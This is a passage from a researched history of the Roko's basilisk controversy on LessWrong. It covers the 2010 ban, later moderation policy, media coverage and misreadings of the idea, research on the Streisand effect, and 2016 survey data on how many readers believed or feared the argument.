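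Some members feared that other topics would be banned too. The same commenter had spent half an hour trying to think of another topic with the same features and had failed. He offered to bet $500 against $50 that no other topic would be banned in the next 20 months, apart from ordinary cases such as spam, threats, stalking and illegal plans. He would break even only if he had about a 91% chance of winning, so he must have been at least that sure. A reader objected that the bet would create "perverse incentives", since anyone who took it would profit by provoking a ban.

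Nobody seems to have accepted the bet, and its 20 months ran out in the summer of 2012, apparently without a second ban. One member wrote, "I should have taken this bet", when he couldn't find one of his posts, but moderators had only moved it to another part of the site.

### The threat from waitingforgodel

Meanwhile, waitingforgodel was trying to pressure Yudkowsky. In the autumn he had vowed to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% whenever a moderator censored a post or comment. On 10 December 2010 he announced in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* that he had carried out the threat twenty minutes after Yudkowsky deleted something.

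He said he knew of a law that would appeal to American conservatives and make an unfriendly AI more likely to come before a friendly one. Each time, he would draw their attention to it by email and perhaps by phone. He denied that this was blackmail. He argued that a state that fines drivers $100 for not wearing a seat belt is only setting the price of an action, and that he was doing the same for the delete button. He chose 0.0001% because he thought Yudkowsky expected the deletion to reduce the risk by that amount, so the two would cancel out and leave no reason to delete. When a reader asked where Yudkowsky had given such an estimate, he checked his copies and found that it had come from another commenter.

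Readers calculated that a one-in-a-million increase in the risk of extinction, with a world population of 6.79 billion, meant 6,790 expected deaths, not counting all the people who would never be born. Another reader observed that extinction would be certain if one person in six thousand did the same. He didn't believe the figure, and thought that a few emails changed the risk by 10<sup>−15</sup> at most, which would reduce the expected toll by a factor of a billion, to less than one hundred-thousandth of a death. But waitingforgodel said he believed his own number, and people were appalled that he thought he had just killed thousands of strangers over a deleted comment.

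Members who shared waitingforgodel's dislike of the ban abandoned him. One, who had been voting his comments up, told him he could hear "the high-ground falling out from under you", and said the traditional way to defy a censor was to spread the censored material. In a longer reply, a member objected to the seat-belt comparison because the fine falls on the driver who breaks the law, whereas this threat fell on everyone in the world. Governments can also lose voters over bad laws, and forums can lose members over bad rules, but waitingforgodel answered to nobody. Someone invited his remaining supporters to find another site, much as Yudkowsky's 2009 essay had recommended. Others welcomed him as LessWrong's first supervillain. The post's score fell to about −75.

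By waitingforgodel's own account, Yudkowsky ignored the threat. In July he had recommended the same policy for dealing with distant superintelligences, and now he applied it to a real blackmailer who had messaged him. Waitingforgodel promised to continue, so the threats didn't stop at once, but ignoring them gave nobody else a reason to try the same thing. One reader recommended ignoring "the present silly person" for that reason.

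The thread produced one practical suggestion, which was to put the upsetting comments into ROT13 so that nobody could read them without choosing to decode them. Several members liked this, but at least one preferred to keep such discussions off the site because he doubted he could resist reading comments with a warning about dangerous ideas.

### Glad, amused or sorry

Members who replied to waitingforgodel also differed in how they felt about the ban. A member called Leonhart had never read the post and was "PLEASED" that Yudkowsky had removed it. He said he had strong evidence that Yudkowsky was the better decision theorist, and he resented waitingforgodel for making him more likely to see the idea by accident. He wondered how many others were only playing along to keep the peace. One member answered that he was. He thought a power struggle on a website he visited was unlikely to affect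 his life, but still far more likely to do so than the Dangerous Idea.

Many readers found the idea silly. One tracked it down as soon as he heard about the controversy and was disappointed, but later in the same discussion he decided that it might lead to worse ideas and that people shouldn't look for it. Another said he was evidently "dumb and ignorant enough" to have thought it ridiculous, and that this seemed to be a common reaction.

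Several members regretted reading the post. Alicorn, a regular contributor, said it was the only thing she knew and wished she did not know, and at least one other member said the same. For one member, the ban seems to have triggered distress that the post had not. He had read the original in July and thought nothing of it, but became severely distressed later, when he read that Yudkowsky had censored it and concluded that people he respected were taking it seriously. He attributed much of his distress to isolation and existing anxiety, and urged the community to look after its mental health.

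A few people changed their minds in the other direction. One had objected on principle to the rule "don't think about it", arguing that truly toxic ideas must be very rare and that a habit of suppressing curiosity is harmful. He withdrew the objection when he learned that the idea had already hurt some readers. Another member, JoshuaZ, distinguished the basilisk itself, an AI that would really punish people, from the "pseudo-basilisk", the distress that the idea was already causing. Others adopted this distinction. JoshuaZ considered the basilisk itself very unlikely but thought the distress might justify the ban, though on the whole he remained unconvinced.

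Others wanted at least an official explanation. Members discussed adding one to the site's FAQ but soon saw that it would send new members looking for the post. Someone jokingly proposed "Roko's Rule", which held that about once a quarter somebody will suggest hiding the basilisk and so introduce it to a new generation of readers. One serious proposal was a questionnaire, given before people saw the idea, to identify those likely to regret reading it.

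One member in that discussion was more sympathetic to the moderators. He asked readers to imagine a small group in the 1970s who had thought of molecular machines and feared that such machines could destroy the world. Outside experts couldn't reassure them without hearing the idea, so the group would keep it secret until they had worked out the whole theory, and they would look neurotic to outsiders. He believed LessWrong's theorists were likewise waiting for a finished decision theory before they would discuss the basilisk openly. But he thought that the basilisk, unlike the destructive machines, was an illusion, and that secrecy was only delaying the theory that would show this.

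### Rules in writing

For two years members had complained that nobody could say what the moderators would delete. Yudkowsky tried to answer this in December 2012, starting with a rule about violence rather than the basilisk. A member had written a post that, as others described it, advocated violence against particular people. Yudkowsky proposed letting moderators delete anything that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable real people or groups. His main reasons were that talking about such violence makes it more likely and makes LessWrong look bad. He added that moderators might also remove discussion of breaking laws "actually enforced against middle-class people", such as the law against kidnapping. He asked members whether the plan would have consequences he had overlooked, not whether they liked it.

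Members pointed out that opponents of taxation regard it as violence, that opponents of abortion say the same of abortion, and that communists advocate revolution. One member asked what the rule on crime would have covered 50, 100 and 250 years earlier, which would include helping slaves to escape. Someone replied that abolitionists were wise not to announce their plans publicly either. Someone else warned that once a forum starts removing posts, it appears to endorse the ones it leaves up. Others thought that a special rule against discussing violence would suggest to outsiders that LessWrong had a problem with violence.

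Probably the best practical objection to the ban was that the existing system had worked, since the author had taken his post down after other members criticised it. People were also morally uneasy that Yudkowsky had defended the rule as public relations. One offered a shorter version, that members don't discuss attacking identifiable people "because we're not assholes". A student who had planned to give SIAI $100 said that Yudkowsky's answers to the critics had made him reconsider.

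Yudkowsky was concerned about appearances because critics kept claiming that SIAI's warnings about AI would logically justify attacks on AI researchers. He wanted to be able to point to a LessWrong policy of deleting even hypothetical discussion of such attacks. An anonymous member replied that issuing the warnings carried responsibility, just as someone who wrongly tells bystanders that a stranger's phone will set off a bomb is partly to blame if they attack the stranger, even if he never told them to attack.

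Members were still debating this rule years later, with better arguments on both sides. One said he had stopped worrying that anyone on LessWrong would talk others into violence, because plenty of people were ready to argue back. He feared that visible deletions would make outsiders suspect the community of secretly sympathizing with violence, and compared removing such comments to destroying a police officer's body-camera footage. His opponent was more worried that the few people willing to commit violence would find each other through the site. He suggested moving the comments from the discussion to a log for established users and the police.

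Later that month Yudkowsky published a general policy, which he described in *meta deletion policy* (2012) as an attempt to write down the informal rules he had been following. It covered spam, harassment, the posting of personal information and several less usual cases. Readers could use it to see what to expect, but it did not oblige moderators to delete anything. Members noticed that the basilisk did not fit the entry on information hazards, which excluded "mental health reasons". It did fit another entry, for topics that moderators had asked people to stop discussing. Because that entry could cover anything else too, one member thought it made the rest of the list more or less redundant.

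Yudkowsky had illustrated the danger of repeating harmful material with an episode of *Pokémon* whose flashing lights sent 685 Japanese children to hospital. He wrote that most of them had seen the flashes in news reports about the episode. Readers checked this claim, and one quoted an account in which the lights flashed at about 6:51 p.m. and 618 children had reached hospital by 7:30, before news broadcasts repeated the sequence. The broadcasts did make more children ill, so the example still supported his point, but much less strongly.

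Wei Dai compared the ban with how he ran his own older mailing list, which had no written policy. He removed only spam and the occasional completely off-topic message, and the list had run for at least a decade without serious trouble. He would have liked Yudkowsky to be similarly "hands off", but he attributed their disagreement to differences in values or personality that discussion could not settle, and said he felt "powerless to do anything about it". Dai's list was smaller and had no institute's reputation to protect, which may partly explain the difference in moderation.

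### The end of the ban and the new moderators

Almost three years later, in October 2015, Bensinger told members in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* that the ban "isn't in effect anymore", without saying when it had ended. Moderators could still remove poor discussions of the basilisk, as they could on any subject. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky had handled the affair badly whether or not Roko's argument could be repaired. If someone might repair it, scolding Roko in public was foolish, and if nobody could, keeping the subject closed for years was a poor way to teach people to be careful with dangerous information.

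The team that rebuilt LessWrong in 2017 gave post authors much of the moderator's power. Under the rules explained early the next year in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, authors with 100 karma could moderate comments on their personal blog posts, and those with 2,000 could also do so on their front-page posts. They had to announce a moderation style in advance: "Easy Going", "Norm Enforcing" or "Reign of Terror", the last for authors who delete anything they find annoying. They could delete comments, with or without a public notice, and ban a user from one of their own posts or from all of them. The software also began sending users the text of their deleted comments, which a member had asked for in 2012.

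Yudkowsky influenced this too. The team said that he would be happy to publish on the new site only if he could delete comments, and that he had asked to be able to do so without leaving a trace. The team also had its own reasons, including a banned user who had left more than a hundred comments on a single post. One member called the karma thresholds "suspiciously convenient" because they gave the full powers to Yudkowsky and very few others. Another, Said Achmiz, called invisible deletion a recipe for disaster and asked for at least a public log of moderators' actions. The team liked the idea, and LessWrong now has such a log. Under those rules, members in 2010 could have seen that comments were being deleted and who was deleting them.

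In June 2023 the team announced automatic rate limits, which restrict how often some users can post. Members were still arguing about authors' powers in the summer of 2025, and some linked to Yudkowsky's 2009 essay. One critic said he did not trust himself, or anyone else, to decide whether to silence the people who disagreed with him most effectively. One moderator answered that a banned critic could write a separate post, where more people would see the criticism. Another admitted that bans might suppress some criticism, but thought authors needed a way to avoid people who had treated them badly elsewhere. Achmiz preferred a button that would hide a person's comments from the author but leave them visible to everyone else. He later became the subject of a moderation post, "Banning Said Achmiz", and members were still replying to it in May 2026.

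## How did a deleted forum post become famous?

The ban applied only on LessWrong, so people elsewhere could freely discuss the post Yudkowsky had deleted. For some months it had no settled name, and members called it "the Forbidden Post". A commenter under the original had noticed its resemblance to the deadly image in Langford's story. In February 2011 a user called cousin_it wrote "Roko's basilisk", the earliest use that RationalWiki's editors found. They also report that Google searches for the phrase rose sharply only in late 2012, more than two years after the deletion.

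### The wiki that would discuss it

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added some lines to RationalWiki's existing page about LessWrong. The lines described an idea "so utterly Cuthulian (sic) in nature", after H. P. Lovecraft's monster Cthulhu, that LessWrong had to censor it for its members' sanity. The editor did not say what the idea was, but assured readers, "Yes they really do believe that." LessWrong's article on the basilisk, which preserves the passage, says the editor inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. The editor was right about the deletions and the complaints, but had no other evidence for the claim about belief, and most of the members who answered Roko had rejected his argument.

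RationalWiki's editors say they turned those lines into a full article to help distressed LessWrong readers. These readers could not discuss the idea on LessWrong, and they began emailing the editors because RationalWiki was almost the only other site that mentioned it. The editor who says he started the article explained in July 2014 that these readers were obsessing over the basilisk even though they knew it was silly, and that "individual email doesn't scale". He said he had received no such emails since. The editors also point out that the comments Yudkowsky deleted were full of counterarguments, so the ban kept the rebuttals from the people who most needed them. Their article includes a long section of rebuttals and advice for worried readers, which suggests seeing a therapist. Only the editors can vouch for the emails, but their complaint about the missing rebuttals is fair however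 many emails they received.

TracingWoodgrains gives a less flattering account in *Reliable Sources*, a hostile history of David Gerard, who helps run RationalWiki and is a Wikipedia administrator. Gerard posted on LessWrong from October 2010 until 2014, usually politely. Soon after the deletion he predicted that the affair "will be in every history of the site forever", and from early 2013 he edited RationalWiki's basilisk article hundreds of times. TracingWoodgrains, who admits to strong opinions about the matter, thinks Gerard was determined to make the prediction come true. The edits show that Gerard was persistent, but not why. He may have wanted to help frightened readers and also enjoyed embarrassing a site that increasingly repelled him.

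Other writers were picking up the story by then. In July 2012 Nitasha Tiku mentioned it in an article on New York's futurists for BetaBeat, the New York Observer's technology site, when LessWrong members still avoided speaking of it aloud. Charles Stross blogged about it in February 2013. One of his Twitter followers compared it to The Game, a joke in which anyone who thinks of The Game has lost, and added, "I retweeted so all my friends lost too." LessWrong's article similarly compares it to online horror stories and links to shocking pictures, which people pass on partly as a prank. An idea that supposedly harms whoever hears it suits this kind of prank because people can enjoy passing it on to friends without believing it.

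Yudkowsky joined the public discussion about two and a half years after Roko's post, in a Reddit thread he promised not to censor. He tried to replace the name "Roko's basilisk" with an obscene one of his own, but it did not catch on. RationalWiki's editors complained that he kept calling his opponents' arguments flawed without identifying the flaws, apparently because he thought explaining them might be dangerous.

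### Slate tells everyone

On 17 July 2014 the online magazine Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach argued that for anyone committed to timeless decision theory, thinking about this sort of bargain "literally makes it more likely to happen", and that at least some LessWrong members held all the beliefs required. For them, he wrote, it was "quite literally forbidden knowledge". He did not say that the basilisk was likely to exist, and he quoted a friend's remark that belief in it might be a "referendum on autism".

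Auerbach's main evidence was Yudkowsky's behavior. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger objected that Auerbach had called members "freaked out" without asking how many, if any, believed the argument. LessWrong's article makes a similar objection to later coverage, in which writers cited only the moderation as evidence that members were worried. But it concedes that the ban made better evidence hard to collect; a journalist looking for members' views in 2014 would have found pages of deleted comments.

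The reported harm grew as writers repeated the story. Roko had mentioned one person at SIAI who was having nightmares. After deleting the post, Yudkowsky left a notice saying that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Slate then described several LessWrong users who had nightmares and whom Roko had "brought to the point of breakdown", which is more than either Roko or Yudkowsky had said. A later critic of AI doomsayers quoted Slate's sentence in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* as a sign of how much power rationalists attribute to superintelligence.

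Wikipedia's article on LessWrong had a similar problem. It eventually said that, according to Yudkowsky, the post had given some readers nervous breakdowns. A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three sources cited for this claim and did not find it in any of them. It seemed to come from an Observer article cited elsewhere on the page, which presented it as rumour.

The day after Slate's article came out, a Wikipedia administrator called Sandstein added a section on the basilisk to the encyclopedia's LessWrong page. TracingWoodgrains reports that Gerard began editing that section a day later and became the page's main custodian. When other editors merged the basilisk into the general history of the site, he separated it again. He also tried to keep a statement that the taboo had lasted five years, failed, and restored it six months later. By LessWrong's own account, the ban lasted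 about five years, so he was broadly right on this point.

The members who discussed Auerbach's article in *Another LessWrongers are crazy article* were less upset than one might expect. One called it the best free publicity the site could hope for and said even a grandmother could follow its explanation of Newcomb's problem. Another thought that explanation was wrong, because the Predictor doesn't need to simulate the whole universe to guess what somebody will do. A third had been recommending LessWrong to reporters who interviewed him about Bitcoin. Several had shown interest, but no stories had resulted, and he wondered why unfavourable coverage was so much easier to get. Someone else suspected that members were encouraging unfavourable coverage, since any journalist who wrote about the basilisk would get a long LessWrong discussion and extra traffic.

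### A joke in the hover text

Four months later a web comic brought the name to a much larger audience. xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment*, published on 21 November 2014, is about the idea that a superintelligence could talk its way out of any container. A character explains this beside a box marked "Do not open", and his companion reaches for the box. The basilisk appears only in the text that pops up when a reader hovers over the picture. In that text, which the fan site explain xkcd reproduces in its guide *AI-Box Experiment*, the speaker hopes to create an AI that will eternally torture anyone who did not mock "the Roko's Basilisk people".

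Randall Munroe, who draws xkcd, offered no explanation, so curious readers had to search for one, and Google's first result was RationalWiki's article. One member protested in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* that "the first rule of basilisks" is not to cause thousands of people to google for them. Another took the problem of containing an AI seriously and was annoyed that many readers would now encounter it alongside a far more speculative idea that the comic invited them to mock.

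Yudkowsky wrote a long comment attacking RationalWiki on Reddit's xkcd forum. The comic had not mentioned RationalWiki and, according to one LessWrong member, neither had anyone in the discussion. The forum's moderators deleted his comment for breaking their rule against being antagonistic, then restored an edited version. On LessWrong, a member said he had no right to complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki after he had stopped them learning about it from LessWrong. Somebody else drafted a cheerful apology for him to use instead. The most popular idea was to sell plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI and offer one to anyone who accused LessWrong of being terrified.

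The same discussion also turned to a more recent dispute. Some months earlier, Yudkowsky had removed people from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning, and one of them noticed that several of those removed had commented on the Slate article. Yudkowsky answered that he had banned everyone he saw making more than one stupid comment, and that people mocking the basilisk were a legitimate target. A member replied that the basilisk affair should have taught him that censorship has downsides. Several others asked for a plain official page for curious visitors, and LessWrong published one the following October.

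### From a warning to a demand

By then many people had the argument backwards. Roko had used the threat of punishment as a reason not to build an AI based on CEV. But in August 2014 Business Insider told its readers, "You better help the robots make the world a better place". The website Outer Places said Roko had claimed that everyone should work to appease an all-powerful AI.

Bensinger traced the mistake to RationalWiki. An earlier version of its introduction called the basilisk "an argument used" to persuade people to accept certain beliefs about the singularity, "or even donate money". Bensinger complained that nobody ever named a person who had used it that way. He thought other sites had repeated the claim until it looked well established. He called this "citogenesis", a word from another xkcd comic for the way errors become accepted as fact when writers cite one another. He thought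 it much worse to extort money with a bad argument than to own a blog where someone once posted one.

Bensinger offered this history as a reconstruction, and he did not show that Business Insider's writer had used RationalWiki. A reader could make the same mistake from Roko's post itself. The paragraph people usually quote says the AI's threat "would act as an incentive to get people to donate more". Roko then suggested a cheap way for donors to satisfy the AI, which sounds like advice on living with the threat. He said later, in the comments, that he was on the side of the mob with pitchforks. Bensinger blamed the mistake on the post's density, the way the argument continued into the discussion, and people's habit of fitting a strange idea to the nearest religious story.

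The ban made all these mistakes harder to correct, because members who knew what Roko had meant could not explain it on LessWrong, and for several years RationalWiki was the main source. Its editors improved the article, which by March 2021 said that Roko had wanted SIAI to give up CEV and was partly trying to point out a possible flaw in it. But the introduction still repeated the old mistake of presenting the basilisk as a reason to support the development of AI.

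### Grimes, Musk and television

The musician Grimes used only the idea of an AI that tortures people. Her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood" features a character called Rococo Basilisk, whom she described as doomed to eternal torture by an artificial intelligence and also "kind of like Marie Antoinette". In 2018 Elon Musk, whom Roko's post had mentioned in passing, thought of the same pun and contacted her. She said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke, and they began a relationship. Gossip columns then explained acausal blackmail to their readers. *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, published in The Conversation, presents readers with a choice to "help to create or stall" the basilisk; Roko preferred stalling. Later that year, publicity for Grimes's song "We Appreciate Power" included the joke that the AI overlords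 would be kinder to anyone who listened to it.

Scriptwriters preferred the reversed version because it gives a character a reason to act. In a 2018 episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, the programmer Gilfoyle agrees to work on an AI because "our digital overlords" will punish anyone who did not help them. In a role-playing game published the same year, the villain instead plans to torture the people who created the AI and spare those who opposed it.

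RationalWiki's long list of such works includes some that merely resemble the basilisk. Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, in which societies punish the dead in simulated hells, appeared within months of Roko's post and almost certainly was not influenced by it. The editors also list two episodes of *Black Mirror* in which people torture digital copies of human minds, but they don't show that the writer, Charlie Brooker, had Roko in mind. "Plaything", a 2025 episode of the same series about a man who devotes his life to a colony of digital creatures, does refer to the thought experiment. References like this are good evidence that the name had become familiar, but they don't show what anyone on LessWrong believed.

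Some accounts were more careful. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post by a writer who knew LessWrong well, recommended RationalWiki as "the definitive source" but doubted that members had taken the idea very seriously. In March 2025, *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the popular science site IFLScience, quoted Roko's paragraph about donors, which showed readers that the AI he feared would be acting in humanity's interests.

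The reversed version was still in use in September 2026. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko describes the basilisk as a thought experiment popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists", whose conclusion is that anyone who foresees the AI had better help build it. He cites no source for this. The article is mainly about two Anthropic engineers who had warned that AI might kill everyone. Burneko thinks most people in the industry who say such things want the public to accept AI as inevitable, and he calls the basilisk a "deeply evil enticement" to give up on human choice. He wants people to be able to refuse a technology that could destroy them. This is closer to Roko's position than Burneko's readers would guess, since in 2010 Roko was asking SIAI to refuse to build one particular AI.

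### Did the ban make it famous?

The usual explanation for the post's fame is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws more attention to it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million over an aerial picture of her Malibu house, taken for a public record of coastal erosion. Before the lawsuit, the picture had been downloaded six times, including twice by her own lawyers. In the month after the news broke, more than 420,000 people visited the website hosting it.

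There are no such clear figures for the basilisk, which spread far more slowly. To show a Streisand effect, we would need to know how much attention Roko's post would have received if Yudkowsky had left it alone. One member discussing the Slate article guessed that the post would have become about as famous anyway. He thought there would have been fewer complaints about censorship, but critics could have linked to the post as proof that LessWrong members believed in the basilisk.

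Similar posts offer the closest thing to a test of whether deleting Roko's post made it famous. Nobody deleted Stuart Armstrong's two posts of early 2010 about blackmail by an AI, and neither became famous. RationalWiki's editors, who enjoy finding absurdities on LessWrong, say that members often posted silly extensions of the site's ideas and that other members usually voted them down and forgot them. The comparison is imperfect because Roko's post was more lurid than Armstrong's and threatened its own readers, but it suggests that most ideas of this kind stay obscure when moderators leave them alone.

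The sequence of events also suggests that the ban made the post famous. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article because LessWrong would not discuss the subject, Auerbach's story was about forbidden knowledge, and Munroe's joke was about the people rather than the argument. Without the ban, the article would have lost its stated purpose, and the story and the joke would have lost much of their appeal. The ban matters less to what came later, since Grimes could have made her pun about any AI with a memorable name.

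Yudkowsky's tone probably did more damage than the deletion. One member argued that quietly removing the post would have had no lasting effect, and blamed the harm on "hysterical verbal abuse". The insult and the capital letters gave outsiders something to quote and made a technical argument look like a secret that had terrified an expert.

This agrees with Sue Curry Jansen and Brian Martin's *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (2015), which uses case studies rather than statistics. They argue that censors usually try to prevent outrage by hiding the censorship, discrediting its targets, describing it as something else, sending complaints through official channels, and intimidating or rewarding the people involved. Censorship backfires, they argue, when these methods fail. Yudkowsky discredited Roko by calling him an idiot, but at the same time he told everyone there that he was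 suppressing something dangerous.

### The suppressions nobody hears about

Under Bensinger's post, a member called Houshalter objected to the whole idea of the Streisand effect, arguing that people hear about censorship only when it fails, so it might work 99% of the time. If moderators around the web removed 1,000 posts and ten of the removals caused a scandal, the public would hear about only those ten, even though the other 990 had worked.

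Houshalter gave examples from Reddit, where a moderator can remove a comment without its writer finding out. The moderators of its technology forum had used a program that deleted every post about the car maker Tesla, and nobody noticed for over a year. One user had been posting for three years without realising nobody else could see his comments. Another member doubted that this was typical, because an active user would wonder why he never got a reply and could check by opening a second account. He compared the three-year case to women who do not know they are pregnant until they give birth, which happens but is not typical of pregnancies.

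Neither of them could settle the matter with anecdotes. Researchers can get better evidence by picking an act of censorship, whether or not it caused a scandal, and measuring what follows. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts did this in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), using records of millions of actions by Chinese social media users before and after the government blocked Instagram in September 2014. Millions of people got virtual private networks to get around the block. These also gave them access to sites that the government had banned years before, and users who had shown no interest in politics joined Twitter and Facebook and began reading forbidden political pages on Wikipedia.

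Book bans in American libraries have had a similar but smaller effect. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj, Karmegam and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, compared borrowing of banned books with borrowing of similar, unbanned ones. After the bans, borrowing of the banned books rose by 12% on average, and it also rose in states without bans.

An experiment in Beijing supports Houshalter. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students free software for getting past Chinese censorship and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Free access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive news, which they had grown up without. The researchers temporarily encouraged some students to visit foreign news sites, and those students kept reading after the encouragement stopped.

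These studies suggest that suppression tends to backfire when it suddenly and publicly removes something people already want, and tends to work when people hardly know what they are missing. Roko's post resembles the Instagram case, because it had attracted readers and replies before Yudkowsky removed it, and he told them why in capitals. But the studies concern governments and libraries, and none measures how often a forum moderator's deletions backfire. LessWrong's article on the basilisk likewise calls the affair an isolated and unusual incident from which it may be impossible to draw strong conclusions. LessWrong's moderators could also delete comments silently in 2010, so outsiders would have had nothing to write about when a deletion there worked as intended.

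## How many people believed or feared the basilisk, and did anyone come to harm?

Journalists wrote about frightened LessWrong members in 2014, but neither they nor the members had figures on how many people were afraid. When somebody asked that July how many posters thought the danger was real, one member guessed that fewer than ten of the people who knew the argument believed it. The member thought that rather more people avoided the argument just in case, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted, and that LessWrong was odd mainly in being "unusually accommodating of people who worry about the basilisk".

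RationalWiki's editors thought the concern went further. Their article *Roko's basilisk* says some posters tried to work out how to erase evidence of their lives so that a future AI could not reconstruct and torture them. It also quotes a former advocacy director of MIRI, who said in 2013 that people were "being foolish" not to take the idea seriously. Examples could not settle the matter for either side, because the member's guess also allowed for a few such people.

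### The 2016 survey

LessWrong's survey first asked about the basilisk in 2016. That year's survey ran from 24 March to 1 May and drew 3,083 respondents, about twice as many as the previous survey in 2014. The organiser gave the basilisk a whole section because one or two questions would have left the results open to "rampant speculation".

The survey took place nearly six years after Roko's post, and its organiser called it the Diaspora Survey because many readers had moved from LessWrong to other blogs. Among those who answered the questions about reading habits, 64% regularly read Slate Star Codex and only 13% regularly read LessWrong. Half of the respondents were 26 or younger, 84% said their sex was male, and just over half lived in the United States.

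Of the 2,077 people who said whether they knew the thought experiment, 73% did, 8% had heard of it without knowing what it was, and 19% had never heard of it. About a fifth of those who knew the argument had read it in Roko's post and about a fifth on RationalWiki, while 15% had found it on LessWrong's wiki, 14% had heard it by word of mouth, and 11% had found it on Reddit. News articles and xkcd together accounted for only 8%, so the 2014 publicity had introduced few of these readers to the idea. RationalWiki's editors say Yudkowsky deleted the post within four hours, so most of the 323 people who named it as their source had presumably read a copy.

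The three main questions produced these answers:

| Question | Yes | Yes, with a qualification | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%) | 1,055 (71.8%) |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%) | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you currently worrying about it? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%) | 1,522 (94.5%) |

The qualified answer to the first question was that the argument was correct but its conclusions did not apply "for other reasons". The qualified answer to the other two was "only because I worry about everything".

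### How many of the 75 meant it?

In any poll, a few people will agree to almost anything because they are joking, careless or confused. Scott Alexander called their share the "lizardman constant", after a 2013 poll in which 4% of Americans said that shape-shifting reptiles control the world. If 4% of the 1,469 people who judged Roko's argument called it correct for these reasons, they would make up about 59 of the 75 who did so, leaving about 16.

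The organiser had expected no more than a couple of per cent to say yes, and regretted not including a control question such as "Do you believe Barack Obama is a hippopotamus?" One could then have subtracted the share of people who affirmed something absurd. Because the survey had no such question, the 4% estimate of that share comes from a poll of a very different public.

Elsewhere, however, the survey asked about a story and a blog that the organiser had invented to catch people who claimed to read everything. Of about 1,700 people, only six said they had read the whole story, and 36 (about 2%) said they read the blog at least rarely. In the unfiltered data, seven people claimed to have finished the story, and only one of them was among the 75 who believed in the basilisk.

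These traps suggest that the respondents were less careless than the lizardman constant implies, so it would be wrong to dismiss nearly all of the 75 as noise. But the traps don't detect joke answers very well, because someone who would enjoy declaring that Roko was right may see little fun in claiming to have read an obscure story.

Eight of the 75 had said earlier that they had heard of the basilisk but did not know what it was, so they evidently did not know what they were agreeing to. When asked whether thought experiments like the basilisk were dangerous, only about half of the 75 answered that they were, for reasons of decision theory. Someone who thinks an AI will torture people for having understood an argument ought to consider the argument dangerous in that way. Counting only those who did leaves about 36 consistent believers, or 2.5% of those who judged the argument.

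There is also reason to think the true number was higher, because a believer might have skipped the questions or pretended never to have heard of the subject. Eight people refused to say whether they knew of the basilisk but answered the depression question straight after the section. If all eight were secret believers, the share would rise from 5.1% to 5.6%, but there is no way to count the people who lied. The organiser knew many LessWrong members, doubted that any of them would call the argument correct, and thought most would take offence at the question.

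The middle group is harder to interpret. A person can agree that Roko's conclusion follows from his assumptions but reject the assumptions, or think that an AI might gain from making such threats but that refusing to give in removes the gain. The organiser counted these people as finding the argument "structurally correct" and noticed that they were about as likely to donate to MIRI as people who rejected it outright. Most people in the two groups combined had said they did not accept the argument's conclusion, so critics who added the groups together and reported that 28% accepted the argument would overstate its support.

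All these figures come from people who chose to take a survey that typically lasted about 40 minutes, and fewer than half of the 3,083 respondents judged Roko's argument. RationalWiki's editors concede that the sample is not statistically valid, but think it shows "non-negligible ongoing concern" six years after the post. That is a fair reading for 2016, but the survey is a weaker guide to 2010, because anyone the idea had driven away from the community was unlikely to take its survey six years later, and many respondents had joined after 2010.

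### Danger without belief

Just over half of those who answered the question about danger said basilisk-like thought experiments were not dangerous at all. The most common worry, chosen by 253 people, was that they made everyone involved look foolish. Another 194 thought them dangerous for other social reasons, such as their possible use by a cult. Decision theory worried 199 people, 136 of whom were also concerned about social dangers.

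So at least 163 people thought that something in this family of ideas might be hazardous on decision-theoretic grounds but did not give a plain yes to Roko's argument. Yudkowsky described a similar position in 2014, when he said he had rejected Roko's version but feared that some variant might work. This also explains why counts of believers and counts of worriers could differ so much.

Roko was afraid even though he thought the danger unlikely. When he wrote in December 2010 that he wished he had never learned about these ideas, he put the chance of the harm he had in mind at roughly 1 in 500. For someone who multiplies outcomes by their probabilities, a 1-in-500 chance of a thousand years of torture is as bad as two years of torture for certain. A reader taught to reason this way could think the argument almost certainly wrong and still be afraid.

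Some respondents sounded more tired of the basilisk than afraid of it in their written remarks. One, quoted in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, called it "silly and mildly off-putting" but found the rest of the site too useful to give up. Another complained that everyone, inside and outside LessWrong, had focused so much on how ridiculous the basilisk was that they had neglected more plausible ideas about acausal trade.

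### A minute's worry

The organiser also asked for the longest time each person had spent worrying about the basilisk. Of 1,518 people, 714 said they had never worried. The other 804 answered as follows:

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share of all who answered | Share of those who had worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | 237 | 15.6% | 29.5% |
| A minute | 298 | 19.6% | 37.1% |
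| An hour | 176 | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| A day to a week | 80 | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| A month or longer | 13 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

The organiser's write-up mistakenly gives 93.8% as the share of worriers who had not worried for more than an hour. That percentage includes the 714 people who had never worried at all. Among the 804 who had, the correct figure is about 88%, which means that about one worrier in nine had worried for more than an hour, rather than about one in sixteen.

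The answers also look inconsistent. More than half of the people who answered this question (804) reported some worry, yet only 331 people, about a fifth, had said they had ever felt anxiety. At least 473 people therefore reported worrying about the basilisk without reporting any anxiety about it.

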